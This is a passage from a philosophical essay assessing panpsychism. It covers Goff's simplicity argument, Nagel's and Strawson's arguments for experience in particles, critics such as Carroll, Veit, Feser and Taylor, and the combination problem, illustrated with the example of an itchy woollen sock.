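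Hossenfelder's accusation of renaming is less fair. Goff claims that there is something it is like to be an electron, which is either true or false, whatever word we use for spin. But identifying a particle's properties with forms of experience raises two problems. A particle has only a handful of properties, and McGinn, in *An Argument Against Panpsychism*, doubts that so few could supply the whole range of human experience. Goff also adds a claim about the electron's properties, even though he adds no new properties. A physicist can accept that electrons have charge without saying what charge is in itself, and this is a safer position unless there is a reason to accept Goff's further claim.

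### Whether experience is a datum

Goff's argument for it is that we know from our own case that experience exists. Scientists postulate unobservable things, such as quarks, to explain what everyone can observe. With consciousness, the thing to be explained is itself not publicly observable, since nobody can look into the sock wearer's head and see the itch. The philosopher Mattias Michel suggested to him that dinosaurs are no different, because nobody can observe them now. Goff replied that all our evidence for dinosaurs is public, while some of our evidence about consciousness is not. He therefore thinks a complete theory has to explain the itch as well as the scratching.

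Carroll denies that there is any private evidence of this sort. He compares a purely physical world with a world based on consciousness in which all matter moves in exactly the same way. People in both worlds say, "I have conscious experiences," and a zombie would say it too, wrongly. The same particles and forces produce the sentence in both worlds, so saying it is no evidence of which world the speaker lives in.

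This objection is strong against views on which experience has no effects, but weaker against Goff, who holds that the wearer's experiences cause the wearer's words. Goff can also say that his evidence is the itch, which a zombie doesn't have, rather than the sentence. Carroll could answer that the wearer's brain would be in the same state with or without the itch, and that a belief that would be there in both cases can't be trusted. But Carroll thinks that the purely physical world does contain experience. In his view, "conscious" is a useful description of certain complicated arrangements of matter, so a person who behaves in every way like a conscious person is one. He therefore accepts that the wearer itches, but denies that the wearer can tell, by attending to the itch, that it is more than physical.

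Dennett went further and held that a science of consciousness has to explain only publicly observable facts. Goff sees no stable position between this and Chalmers's view that experience itself needs explaining. Carroll seems to hold one, though, since he thinks experiences are real and expects a physical explanation of them.

In the formula for comparing theories, the evidence here is that people have itches, and the disagreement is over how strongly each theory predicts this, given everything physicists say about brains. If Carroll is right, the physical facts guarantee the itch, so physicalism predicts it with certainty and no other theory can do better. If Goff is right, nobody could deduce an itch from those facts, and a theory that starts with experience might predict it much more strongly than physicalism.

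Panpsychism might also do no better, because we know from our own case that people have experiences, but nobody has ever felt what an electron feels. Scientific American quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth's complaint that panpsychism "doesn't really explain anything". To answer him, a panpsychist has to show that the experience of particles helps explain an itch, not just insist that the itch is real.

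### Veit and Goff on the blind neuroscientist

Veit doubts that science leaves anything for panpsychists to explain. He believes consciousness evolved to help animals make difficult trade-offs, and that nobody should have expected scientists to explain it completely in fifty years. In February 2026 he published an essay against Goff, *Will Science Ever Explain Consciousness?*, and the two argued in the comments for five days. In *My Debate With Philip Goff*, Veit (2026) thinks neither of them really won.

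Goff began by saying that he does not think our beliefs about our own experience are infallible. He then claimed that a neuroscientist blind from birth could learn everything there is to know about the physical side of colour vision and still never know what it is like to see red. The case is a variant of Frank Jackson's story about Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room.

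Veit answered that a blind neuroscientist would know more about seeing colours than a blind person who had read no science. Researchers who study bats, he thinks, have a much better idea than most of us of what it is like to be a bat. Goff agreed that the neuroscientist could learn a great deal about the structure of colour experience, such as that orange is more like red than like green. But he asked whether she would know the quality of a red experience. Veit's reply doesn't settle that, because she could know more than other blind people and still not know that quality. A physicalist could give a better answer, that the neuroscientist lacks a way of thinking about red experiences rather than a fact about them. Similarly, someone can know everything about water under the name "H2O" without knowing that people call it "water".

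Veit also put a dilemma to Goff. If science never reaches the intrinsic nature of things, it doesn't really explain anything else either, such as why wool stretches. If it does explain such things, it sometimes reaches their intrinsic nature, and it might do so for consciousness. Goff could accept that physicists leave out the intrinsic nature of wool but deny that this spoils their explanation. Stretching is something a fibre does, so a full account of what its parts do is enough to explain it. He would say that an itch is more than something the wearer does. Veit would deny this, so the dilemma leaves their original disagreement unresolved.

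The same problem arises with pain. Veit holds that some things feel bad ultimately because such feelings helped animals survive. One comment objected that this explains where the feeling came from but takes for granted that there is a feeling. That seems right to me, although evolution may still explain why burns hurt and food tastes good rather than the other way round.

Suppose that Goff is right about the blind neuroscientist. Then she doesn't know what red is like for people who can see it, which is a reason to doubt that physical science gives us the whole truth about people. But we can't yet conclude anything from this about the electrons in a sock.

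## Arguments for giving experience to particles

Even if physical science leaves out what experience is like, only people and animals might have it. Panpsychists need a further argument to extend experience to particles such as electrons, and they have two main ones. Thomas Nagel and the philosopher Galen Strawson argue that experience could not arise from matter that had none. Goff argues that experience is the only thing we know about what matter is in itself, so the simplest guess is that all matter is similar.

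### Nagel's four premises

In *Panpsychism* (1979), Nagel set out four premises, each of which he thought more plausible than its denial:

1. Material composition: a living organism consists of nothing but matter, and any matter could become part of one.
2. Nonreductionism: an organism's mental states are not physical properties, and its physical properties alone do not imply them.
3. Realism: mental states are nevertheless properties of the organism.
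4. Nonemergence: apart from its relations to other things, all the properties of a complex system derive from the properties of its parts and their effects on each other when combined.

If an organism's mental states derive from its parts, but the physical properties of the parts don't imply those states, the parts must have some non-physical properties that do. And if all matter can become part of an organism, all matter must have such properties. Nagel imagines someone bringing matter from another galaxy to Earth, where it passes through grass, a cow's milk and a pregnant woman into her child's brain. A buried sock could take the same route once it had rotted, so its atoms must have whatever properties allow the atoms in a brain to produce experience.

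Nagel defends nonreductionism by arguing that intelligent creatures quite unlike us could fully understand the physical processes in a human brain, but could fully understand what an itch is like only if they were capable of something like an itch themselves. He concludes that no description of brain processes, however complete, could imply what an itch is like. Physicalists can answer him as they answer the argument about the blind neuroscientist, by distinguishing ways of thinking from facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Brian McLaughlin for a reply of this kind.

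Nagel considered realism the weakest premise. He wrote that when a mouse is frightened, it doesn't seem to him that "a small material object is frightened". If fear isn't a property of the organism, there is no reason to look for its basis in the organism's parts. He found one alternative in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, which he read as saying that it can be true that the mouse is frightened even though we can't say what thing has what property. We can only describe the behaviour and circumstances that entitle us to say the mouse is frightened. Nagel objected that this ties experience too closely to human language. Even if we could never tell whether the things coming out of a spaceship were machines or conscious beings, there would still be a right answer. He kept realism because he had nothing better, but warned that nobody has thought of all the possibilities.

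Nagel illustrated nonemergence with a diamond. Its shape, weight and crystal structure follow from the properties of its atoms and how they act on each other. Its glitter and hardness follow from how the atoms act on other things, such as light. When a feature of a thing seems not to follow from its parts, Nagel took this as a sign that we have overlooked some parts or some of their properties.

Nagel's defense of nonemergence depends on his view of causation. He believed that causes make their effects happen, so that, given what heat and water are, water at normal pressure has to boil when it gets hot enough. A law saying that whenever an organism is in physical state P it is in mental state M would describe a correlation without explaining it. Many dualists reject nonemergence by accepting such laws as basic, but Nagel thought this would leave mental states without a causal explanation.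 Philosophers who think causation is just regularity will disagree. Every theory also has some basic laws, and it isn't obvious why a law connecting brains with experiences is less acceptable as a basic law than one connecting charges with forces. Perhaps the best answer is that basic laws elsewhere in science concern simple things, whereas a law about brains would have to mention billions of cells arranged in a particular way.

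Even if all four premises are true, the electrons in a sock might not have experience. Nagel called the new properties mental because we could discover them only by reasoning from mental phenomena. But he thought it slightly more plausible that a single set of properties, neither mental nor physical, underlies both mental and physical phenomena. He was willing to call this panpsychism too, although it is closer to what philosophers now call panprotopsychism. He also supposed that the components of a point of view would not have points of view. He thought it did not follow that trees, rocks or lakes are conscious, though he considered it dogmatic to assume that they are not. He added panpsychism to a list of "hopelessly unacceptable solutions to the mind-body problem".

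### Strawson, liquids and stretchy socks

Strawson (2006), in *Realistic Monism*, draws a stronger conclusion. He argues as follows:

1. Experience is real, and everything real in space and time is physical, so experience is physical.
2. When matter comes together in the way it does in a brain, it constitutes experience with no help from anything else.
3. Matter wholly without experience could not do this, however it was arranged.
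4. So at least some of the basic constituents of matter have experience.

Strawson says physicalism entails panpsychism, but he uses "physicalism" in an unusual way, applying "physical" to tables, chairs and experiences alike, whatever their nature turns out to be. He regards physicalism in the usual sense as a denial that experience exists. He therefore addresses his argument to people who believe experience is made of matter and agree that physicists and neuroscientists can't fully describe it.

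The obvious objection is that wholes often have properties that their parts lack. No molecule of water is liquid, but many of them together are. Strawson replies that this isn't mysterious. Molecules that slide past each other instead of locking into a lattice simply are a liquid, and we can see this using only ideas such as shape, mass, charge and motion. The same goes for the hexagonal cells that form in a tray of oil heated from below. A knitted sock stretches much further than its yarn because the loops change shape, and someone who knew all about the yarn and the loops could work this out. But nobody can see how to work out from the charges and motions of particles that there will be an itch.

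Strawson thinks experience cannot come from matter wholly without it, and that this is more than a limit on what we can work out. If one thing really comes from another, it must do so because of something about that other thing. Otherwise its appearance would be a miracle every time, even though it happened regularly. Getting experience from matter without experience would be like getting things that take up space from things that are not in space at all.

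Biologists once faced a similar puzzle about life. Nineteenth-century vitalists doubted that living things could come from lifeless matter, but hardly anyone doubts it now. Strawson answers that this puzzle went away only because biologists could set experience aside. Chemists and biologists could explain how an atom-by-atom copy of a child grew and digested food, but not why it felt anything. He adds that many philosophers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries readily regarded animals as machines in every respect except experience, which puzzled them as much as it puzzles us. This is a good reason to think the two cases differ, although the vitalists' mistake should still make us cautious about judging things impossible.

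Strawson admits that he has no argument for his central claim beyond intuition and analogy. He says that if space turned out to come from something non-spatial, this would show only that his analogy was poor, so it is hard to see what example could count against him.

Panprotopsychists can accept that experience must come from something suited to produce it, but say that particles have suitable properties that are not themselves experience. Strawson thinks this still doesn't explain how something that is not experience could produce it. Taylor replies that we understand how molecules make up water because we know the relevant facts about molecules, and that we would understand experience equally well if we knew the relevant facts about particles. The Stanford entry likewise suggests that there may be undiscovered concepts that apply both to experience and to whatever produces it. Strawson's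 answer is that when we explain liquidity, we find that no really new properties were involved, so if someone explained experience in the same way, experience must have been there all along. But this doesn't follow, because the molecules were never liquid. They had other properties that together make up liquidity, and particles could likewise have properties that together make up experience.

Critics also accuse panpsychists of inferring the properties of parts from those of wholes. A sock is knitted, but its electrons are not, and the fact that a brain has experience doesn't by itself show that its electrons do. Nagel and Strawson don't make this inference, since they give a reason why experience in particular would have to come from something in the parts. But their defence depends on that reason. In a 2022 blog post, the philosopher Edward Feser asks why experience could not belong to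 an organism as a whole, as followers of Aristotle believe, without being reducible to anything in its parts. He notes that Goff himself accepts that some wholes have irreducible properties.

Strawson concludes only that some basic constituents of matter have experience. Perhaps, he says, only those with charge do. He would bet against such a deep division in nature, which he thinks would amount to a kind of dualism. Even with that division, the electrons and quarks in a sock would have experience, since they all have charge. But he does not believe "for a moment" that things like stones and tables are subjects. Anthony Freeman collected the paper and seventeen commentaries on it in a book.

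Goff is a panpsychist, but he does not accept this argument. In *Are electrons conscious?* (2017), on Oxford University Press's blog, he points out that panpsychists have yet to explain how trillions of tiny minds could produce a big one. Until they do, he thinks, it isn't clear that they can explain human experience better than panprotopsychists can.

### Goff's simplicity argument

Goff prefers an argument with roots in the 1920s. Strawson quotes Bertrand Russell's remark about the physical world that "it is only its mathematical properties that we can discover". Russell concluded that we can't tell from physics whether matter, in itself, is like the mind or unlike it. The physicist Arthur Eddington went further in 1928. He wrote that physicists know about atoms only from pointer readings on instruments, and don't know what lies behind the readings. A scientist could also learn about Eddington's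 brain from pointer readings, but in that case Eddington knew from the inside that consciousness lay behind them. He thought it "rather silly" to suppose that what lies behind other readings is something incompatible with thought, and then to wonder where thought comes from.

Goff's version has four steps:

1. Matter has an intrinsic nature.
2. Physicists describe what matter does and don't reveal its intrinsic nature.
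3. The only thing we know about the intrinsic nature of matter is that in brains it involves experience.
4. The simplest hypothesis is that the rest of matter also has an intrinsic nature that involves experience.

The claim about brains assumes that dualism is false, since otherwise experience would tell us about a soul rather than matter. In *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem*, Goff compares what physicists give us to a black-and-white picture that philosophers have to colour in. We know how to colour in brains, and he proposes to colour in everything else "with the same pen".

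In *The Simplicity Argument for Panpsychism*, Goff responds to the objection that it is simpler to suppose that electrons have no experience. He argues that anyone who thinks electrons have an intrinsic nature has already gone beyond physics, and that if this nature isn't experience, there are two kinds of intrinsic nature where one would do. This is a good reply to someone who claims that the nature of electrons is not experience. It is much weaker against someone who says that electrons have some intrinsic nature and that we don't know what it is, because that person hasn't posited a second kind. The unknown nature might turn out to be experience.

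Goff compares his argument with physicists' choice of special relativity over Lorentz's theory. Both theories fit Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's 1887 experiment, which found no difference in the speed of light depending on its direction relative to the Earth's motion, but special relativity was simpler. Goff argues that human experience likewise supports panpsychism, though it does not prove it, because panpsychism is the simplest theory that fits both experience and physicists' observations.

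The comparison with Einstein's theory doesn't show that panpsychism is simpler than its rivals. Physicists knew what Lorentz's theory contained, so they could see that Einstein had removed the aether from it. If the alternative to panpsychism is an intrinsic nature that nobody can describe, we can't compare the two in the same way.

### Whether matter has an intrinsic nature

Structuralists deny that matter has an intrinsic nature. They think that once we have said how an electron behaves, there is nothing left to say about what it is. Goff agrees that this view would be simpler than panpsychism, but gives two reasons for rejecting it.

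One argument is that structuralists can never finish saying what anything is. Flammable things are disposed to burn, so we know what flammability is only if we know what burning is. If burning is only a disposition to cause something else, we have to ask what that is, and so on. In *The Case For Panpsychism*, Goff gives an example from general relativity, in which mass curves spacetime and the curvature affects how things with mass move. A structuralist can say only that mass is what curves spacetime in a certain way, and that curvature is what makes things with mass move in a certain way. Each definition relies on the other, so neither tells us what mass or curvature is. Russell complained that on such a view all the things in the world would "merely be each other's washing".

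A structuralist could reply that the whole pattern of causes and effects is enough to explain what mass is. Perhaps mass has a place in that pattern that no other property has, and being mass is just having that place. Goff would say that this distinguishes mass from other properties without telling us what any of them is. The two sides seem to disagree about what it takes to explain what something is.

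But even if Goff is right, he has shown only that some properties must have an intrinsic nature. If the curvature of spacetime had one, for example, mass could simply be the power to produce curvature, and the regress would stop there. So the regress doesn't show that an electron's mass or charge has an intrinsic nature. Physicists regard an electron as a disturbance in a quantum field, and a reader suggested to Goff that these fields are the intrinsic nature of electrons. Goff answered that physicists describe fields either mathematically or by what they do, so the same question arises about the fields.

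Goff's other reason is that we know of at least one intrinsic nature from our own case. He thinks that an experience, such as an itch, is more than what it makes a person do, and that arguments like the one about the blind neuroscientist show this. If dualism is false, then brains have an intrinsic nature. He thinks a theory would be very disunified if it gave an intrinsic nature to brains but to nothing else, not even the parts of brains. That is a fair point, because it is hard to understand how a thing with an intrinsic nature could consist entirely of things without one. But it will not persuade a physicalist structuralist, who thinks that an itch is a matter of what the brain does.

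The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell offered Goff a parallel argument about life: some matter is alive, physicists don't tell us whether electrons are, so the simplest guess is that all matter is alive. This is obviously a bad argument, and Goff explains why in *The Problem with Materialism and the Explanatory Power of Panpsychism* (2018). Being alive is a functional property, which means it concerns how a thing or its parts behave. Living things grow and reproduce, and scientists can tell us that electrons don't. Goff concedes that if experience were also a functional property, his argument for panpsychism would fail for the same reason. The exchange led him to see that his argument has force "only if we already have good reason to think materialism is ...", where materialism means physicalism.

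This concession limits the simplicity argument. If someone thinks physicalism is 60% likely to be true, the argument gives her no reason to lower that figure. At most, it could change how she divides the remaining 40% among panpsychism, panprotopsychism, dualism and other views. Goff says that he intended this, and that he has separate arguments against physicalism.

Mitchell replied that there is a position between dualism and physicalism as Goff describes it. He suggested that brain states might guarantee conscious states, even though nobody could reduce the qualities of experience to measurements of the brain. Goff answered that if nothing explains why brain states guarantee experiences, the guarantee is a brute fact. Nagel had the same complaint about laws that link brains to experiences.

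### Brains as a sample

Feser accepts much of what Goff says about physics but calls his inference from brains to matter in general a stark example of hasty generalisation. Brains are a tiny part of the matter on Earth, and as far as we know there are none anywhere else. Human brains total about eleven million tonnes, roughly two parts in a million billion of the Earth's mass. Brains are also the most complex things we know of. Feser thinks it much more likely that most matter, especially the simplest, is radically unlike them.

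Panpsychists can reply that even if brains are unusual, the particles in them are not. Physicists have found no difference between an electron in a brain and an electron in a sock. If we knew that the intrinsic nature of a brain's electrons was experience, it would be reasonable to conclude the same about the sock's electrons, however few electrons are in brains.

But we don't know this about the electrons in a brain. When a sock itches, the wearer is aware of the itch, not of anything a single electron feels. At most, we know that the brain, or some large part of it, has experience. To conclude that its electrons do too, Goff would have to infer something about the parts from a fact about the whole. Taylor calls this a fallacy of composition, although philosophers more often use that name for the opposite inference, from parts to wholes. Goff says only that experience in electrons is the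 simplest hypothesis, not that the brain's experience proves it. So the sampling objection depends on whether it is simpler to suppose that small things are like the large things they make up.

Conscious Entities argues that the simplest conclusion from Goff's own case is that he is the only conscious being. The blog's reasoning is that most of us believe other people are conscious because of what we can observe about them, whereas Goff holds that observable properties are irrelevant to intrinsic nature, and the only intrinsic nature he knows is his own. This objection is weaker than Feser's, because Goff is trying to reduce the number of kinds of intrinsic nature, not the number of conscious beings. A theory on which his brain had experience and other brains had something else would have one kind more. Other people's brains are also very like his, but electrons are not, which is a problem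 for extending experience to them.

Feser also rejects the claim that we have no idea what the intrinsic nature of matter could be, apart from experience. He compares physics to a pen-and-ink drawing of a face. Nobody wonders what mysterious thing could fill in the detail missing from the drawing, because the real face has that detail. In the same way, he argues, physicists leave out the colour and warmth of ordinary things, and the colour of a sock really is in the sock. Goff traces the problem of consciousness to Galileo, who took such qualities out of matter and put them in the mind so that scientists could describe matter mathematically. Feser asks why, if that was a mistake, Goff doesn't put the colour back in the sock instead of putting experience in its electrons. Feser's alternative shows that Goff has overlooked a candidate for the intrinsic nature of matter. But it requires us to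 believe that things have colours, as we see them, when nobody is looking, and many philosophers would find that almost as hard to accept as experience in electrons.

### Continuity between the small and the large

Goff supports the last step of his argument by saying that panpsychism makes the nature of small things continuous with that of large things, while rival theories bring in "complexity, discontinuity and mystery". Taylor objects that continuity is not a merit in a theory. Physicists have found that very small things behave quite differently from large ones, and nobody would think better of a physicist for assuming otherwise. In Taylor's view, scientists discover that things are alike and then look for an explanation, rather than assuming the likeness at the start.

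Goff suggested a counterexample to Taylor. If someone proposed that the law of gravity didn't apply in a certain part of the universe, we would reject the idea, apparently because it would make nature discontinuous. Taylor answered that we would reject it because we have independent support for a theory on which gravity acts on everything with mass, wherever it is.

Taylor's answer is right about gravity today, but it may overstate how little scientists assume. Isaac Newton proposed that the force that makes an apple fall also keeps the Moon in its orbit, and at first he was guessing that nature is the same in both places. He then calculated how fast the Moon should be falling towards the Earth and found that this agreed with its orbit. Assuming continuity can therefore be a good way to form a hypothesis, but Newton's calculation made his credible. Panpsychists can't make a similar check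 on electrons because, as Goff agrees, nobody can observe consciousness directly.

The gravity example also differs from Goff's case. If we suppose that gravity works the same in an unexplored region, we assume that things of one kind behave alike everywhere. The corresponding assumption about experience would be that brains in an unexplored region have experience too, or that electrons there are like electrons here. Critics of panpsychism can accept both. Goff also needs to assume that electrons resemble brains, and the example doesn't support that.

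Goff also says that if we want a picture of reality without gaps, panpsychism may be our only option, because we have no other positive idea of what matter is in itself. Panpsychists can claim to understand at least something about every material property, whereas panprotopsychists have to leave the nature of matter blank. Taylor compares this reasoning to guessing what is in an opaque box. Someone says we should believe there is a ball in it because then we will at least know something about what is inside. But we would know it only if there really were a ball. In the same way, panpsychism fills the gap in our knowledge of electrons only if it is true, so the prospect of filling the gap is not a reason to believe it.

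## Whether experience in the parts explains experience in the whole

Even if electrons have experience, panpsychists still have to connect it to the itch someone feels from a woollen sock, because a theory of consciousness should explain the experiences of people and animals. If all the electrons in a brain could have their experiences while the wearer felt nothing, panpsychists would have added a vast number of subjects of experience to the world without making the itch any less puzzling.

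William James described the difficulty in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), where he attacked a "mind dust" theory current at the time. He argued that if a hundred feelings were packed together as closely as possible, each would remain the feeling it was, "shut in its own skin, windowless", ignorant of the others. A feeling belonging to the whole group would be a hundred-and-first feeling. The hundred might trigger it by some "curious physical law", but nobody could deduce it from them. James also imagined twelve men who are each given one word of a twelve-word sentence. However closely they stand and however hard each thinks of his word, there is no consciousness of the whole sentence.

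James didn't believe that anything really combines. In his paper on phenomenal bonding, Goff quotes him as saying that water is just hydrogen and oxygen atoms in a new position, and that its new properties are only their joint effects on other things, such as our sense organs. On that view, a sock is just threads in a new position. Most people think that water and socks exist and will reject his general claim, but they can still agree with him that feelings don't combine.

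Chalmers divides the combination problem into three, as Cermeño Aínsa explains in *Evaluating Panpsychism* (2025). Panpsychists have to explain how separate subjects could make up a single subject, and how a few simple qualities could make up the many qualities of human experience. They also have to explain how the experiences of particles could together have the structure of human experience, in which an itch can be on the left ankle, just above a patch of warmth.

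### Zombies with conscious particles

In *Why Panpsychism doesn't Help Us Explain Consciousness* (2009), written before he defended panpsychism, Goff turned James's worry into an argument about zombies. Like the zombies Chalmers uses against physicalism, Goff's "microexperiential zombie" is physically identical to a person. Each of its particles has experience, but it has none of the experience we attribute to people based on their behavior. One example is his "itchy twin", whose particles all itch. If someone sticks a knife in the twin, it screams and runs away without feeling pain.

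A panpsychist might say that itching particles are the wrong kind to produce human experience. So Goff considers the most suitable particles he can think of. Suppose a person feels cold and tired and smells roast beef, all at once. In the person's "fragmented twin", one particle feels cold, another feels tired, another smells roast beef, and so on for every quality of the person's experience. We can still conceive that nobody in this case has all these experiences together.

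Using these zombies, we can argue against constitutive panpsychism, the view that human experience consists in the experience of particles:

1. We can coherently conceive of a world physically identical to ours in which every particle has experience but no person or animal does.
2. If we can coherently conceive of such a world, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, then the physical facts and the experiences of particles do not together guarantee the experiences of people.
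4. If constitutive panpsychism is true, they do guarantee them.
5. So constitutive panpsychism is false.

This argument is awkward for panpsychists because many of them reject physicalism because of an almost identical one. A physicalist can escape both arguments by denying that zombies are conceivable. Functionalists do this, since they think that anything that works like a person in every way has a person's experience. But a panpsychist who agreed with them would not need to suppose that particles have experience, and electrons are too simple to work like a mind anyway. Other physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible, just as we can conceive of water without hydrogen though it is impossible. A panpsychist could say the same about microexperiential zombies, but would then have to explain why ordinary zombies are different. Goff sees no relevant difference,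 because both cases involve the same concepts, those of physics and those we use for our own experiences.

Goff doubts that thinking about the fragmented twin for longer would reveal a contradiction, because he accepts a principle he calls No Summing of Subjects. It states that the existence of some subjects, whatever they feel, never by itself entails the existence of another subject. This explains why changing the particles' experiences doesn't help. The principle still allows that a single particle might have the person's whole experience, but Goff thinks this would be absurd. One particle can do little to move a body, and it would be either a huge coincidence or a very strange kind of influence if that particle's experience kept matching the state of the whole body. He compares such an influence to a particle in a dog's bladder being affected by the fact that it is in a dog and not a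 cat.

Some panpsychists don't rely on the zombie argument. Strawson attributes experience to matter because nobody can see how matter entirely without experience could constitute an itch. But a critic can ask him how the experiences of billions of electrons could constitute one. If he replies that they must do so in some way we don't yet understand, physicalists can say the same about the brain.

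### Whether points of view can combine

Goff's argument shows at most that we can't see how subjects could combine, but Sam Coleman argues in *The Real Combination Problem* that they can't. He takes combining to mean what happens when two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom form a water molecule. The atoms share electrons and so change each other, but all three still exist and contribute to the molecule, which would no longer exist if one were removed. If subjects combine in this sense, they have to survive as subjects inside the larger one.

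Coleman imagines a subject called Red, who experiences only red, and another called Blue, who experiences only blue. Suppose they come together. If only one subject is left, at least one of them has stopped existing, and if there are still just the two, they haven't formed anything. So there would have to be a third subject, whom Coleman calls Ub, with Red and Blue as parts. Ub might see purple, or red and blue stripes. But Red's point of view consists in seeing only red, and Ub never sees only red. Coleman concludes that Red's point of view is not part of Ub's, although the redness may be.

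Coleman also asks what would happen if Red disappeared but the redness stayed in Ub's experience. Ub would notice no difference, so Red's point of view was contributing nothing. One might object that the redness would have to disappear with Red. Coleman answers that Ub would also lose the redness if Red merely entered a meditative state without any content, and that losing a whole point of view should make more of a difference to Ub than that.

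The argument from exclusion may be weaker than it looks. Red sees nothing but red, but Red may just be unaware of other experiences. A thread lying alone in a drawer is still the same thread after someone knits it into a sock. In the same way, a single experience of red might belong both to Red and to Ub, who has other experiences as well. The philosopher Luke Roelofs has defended the idea that subjects can share experiences like this. Cermeño Aínsa describes this idea, together with a special bonding relation, as easing the problem without solving it, which seems right. If experiences can be shared, it is coherent for Ub to have Red as a part, but we still don't know why Ub should exist at all.

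Coleman himself accepts panqualityism, the kind of panprotopsychism on which particles have qualities such as redness that nobody experiences. This view doesn't have to explain how subjects combine, but it has to explain how they arise from things that are not subjects. According to Cermeño Aínsa, Coleman appeals to higher-order theories, on which a state is conscious when the system that has it also represents itself as having it. If that is enough to make a subject, physicalists have been right about a large part of the problem. If it isn't, we can conceive of a zombie whose brain contains all the right qualities and represents them, but who does not experience them.

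### A few qualities and many

The problem about qualities is sometimes called the palette problem, because a painter with very few pigments might seem unable to paint everything. It underlies McGinn's doubt that a particle's few properties could supply the whole range of human experience. He allows particles three or four mental properties at most, and perhaps only one.

Physical things also come in great variety, though their particles have only a few properties. McGinn answers that we have good theories of how particles combine to produce this variety. Chemists can explain why keratin forms wool and sugar dissolves in tea from the number and arrangement of atoms in their molecules. But nobody can say what it would mean to arrange bits of experience so that they made up the taste of tea.

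Coleman thinks this problem is much easier than the one about subjects, because we already know of qualities that combine. Red and blue paint make purple, and if we could take the blue away we would have red again. The flavours in a meal make up one overall taste. Roelofs gives a similar reply in *Phenomenal Blending and the Palette Problem* (2014). If experiences can blend, all the ingredients are present in the result even though the person having it can't pick them out. Orange may be a familiar example, since it seems both reddish and yellowish. We can't imagine how most human experiences would arise from the basic ingredients, because we have never experienced those ingredients separately, but Roelofs argues that this doesn't make the idea incoherent.

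This is a reasonable defence, although it is not evidence that experiences do blend in this way. The familiar examples all stay within one sense. Mixing colours gives other colours, never a sound or an itch. Roelofs's basic ingredients would have to form colours in some mixtures and itches in others, so they would probably be unlike anything we know. McGinn would reply that appealing to such ingredients is no better than admitting that the matter is a mystery. He grants that panpsychism might be true in some form, but thinks it gives "only an illusion of understanding".

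Blending also doesn't explain the structure of experience. *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?* gives the example of someone with six experiences, including pain, hunger and a buzzing sound, whose corresponding brain states happen to be arranged in a circle. It doesn't follow that the person experiences a circle, because experiences can be arranged in a pattern without anyone experiencing that pattern. So even if we knew where every particle in the brain was and what it felt, we might not be able to work out that the person feels an itch on the left ankle.

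### A hidden side, a bond or a fusion

Panpsychists have proposed several additions to their theory to explain how experience in particles gives rise to experience in people. In 2009 Goff objected to each that, if it worked, it would work just as well for someone who thinks electrons feel nothing.

One proposal is that an electron's experience has a hidden aspect beyond what it is like to have it. Goff has since used the name "consciousness+" for a property that includes both experience and a further aspect of this kind. We can't discover the hidden aspect through introspection or physics, but someone who knew about it could see why certain particles in a certain arrangement must produce an itch. On this view, microexperiential zombies are conceivable only because we don't know about the hidden aspect. Goff objected in 2009 that if the hidden aspects can produce an itch, we could drop the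 electrons' experience and keep only the hidden aspects, which would be panprotopsychism. A panpsychist could answer that the qualities of the itch come from the electrons' experience and the hidden aspects only combine them. That would give the electrons' experience a role in the explanation, but nobody has yet given an independent reason to think that the roles are divided this way.

Another proposal is that particles make up a larger subject only when they stand in a special relation, which Goff calls phenomenal bonding. Similarly, parts make an engine only when they are related in the right way, so someone who knew about all the parts might still not know that there was an engine. The No Summing of Subjects principle allows for bonding, because it rules out only that subjects produce another subject merely by existing. We have no idea what the bonding relation is like, and in his later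 paper Goff explains why this is to be expected. Physicists describe relations only mathematically or by their effects. Each of us knows what experience is like by attending to the experience of only one subject, so we never come across a relation between subjects. The bond might be a relation that physicists already describe in their way, just as an electron's charge might be an experience.

With this proposal Goff also corrected an earlier claim. He used to think that subjects differ from Lego bricks because seven bricks piled up in the right way guarantee a tower. He now thinks it is coherent, if odd, to say that there are bricks arranged like a tower but no tower, just as someone might say there are only threads arranged like a sock. The difference is instead in what we know about each. Thinking about a Lego brick doesn't reveal its whole nature, so what we can conceive about bricks may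 not be possible. But if attending to a pain tells us exactly what it is to be in pain, we do grasp what we are conceiving when we think of many subjects without a further one. So Goff still accepts that subjects could exist, with all their experiences, without making up a further subject.

Goff admits that his solution leads to "a kind of mysterianism". All we can say about phenomenal bonding is that subjects related by it produce a further subject, which doesn't explain how they do so. Goff's main purpose was to answer the claim that subjects can't possibly make up other subjects, and bonding does answer it. But it doesn't show that experience in particles helps explain an itch. As Goff had said in 2009, a bond between ordinary physical properties might produce an itch just as well, and we understand neither bond.

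Chalmers suggests that the relation might be co-consciousness, which holds between two experiences when the same subject has them together, such as feeling an itch while hearing rain. Cermeño Aínsa reports two difficulties that Chalmers sees with this. If the relation holds among only a few particles, we have to ask what kind of subject twenty quarks make up. If it holds widely, it may link everything, leaving only one subject, the size of the universe.

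The third proposal is fusion, on which the particles' experiences don't survive in the larger one. Seager (2010), in *Panpsychism, Aggregation and Combinatorial Infusion*, first considers whether experience could add up as mass does. A sock's mass is the sum of its threads' masses, which together do everything the sock's mass does. If experience were like that, the wearer's itch would have no role of its own. We also don't understand how experiences could add up, as we do with masses.

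Seager therefore suggests that the larger experience gets its character from the smaller ones but absorbs them, so that only the larger one then exists. His model is a black hole. According to classical physics, a black hole has only three properties, whatever matter formed it: mass, charge and angular momentum (a measure of its rotation). It takes up space but has no parts, and physicists can predict its properties from the matter that formed it. If experiences fuse like this, James's hundred feelings no longer exist, so they can't remain closed off from one another or compete with the new experience to cause what the person does.

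Coleman argues that fusion is strong emergence. When someone melts several gold ingots into one lump, their masses no longer exist separately, but we understand the result because masses add up. If points of view are essentially separate, nothing in their nature would lead them to produce a single joint one. How convincing this is depends on his earlier argument that they are. Cermeño Aínsa also objects that fusing billions of simple experiences seems more likely to blur them than to produce anything as detailed as human experience. Seager's black hole model makes this problem worse, since a black hole loses nearly all the detail of the matter that formed it.

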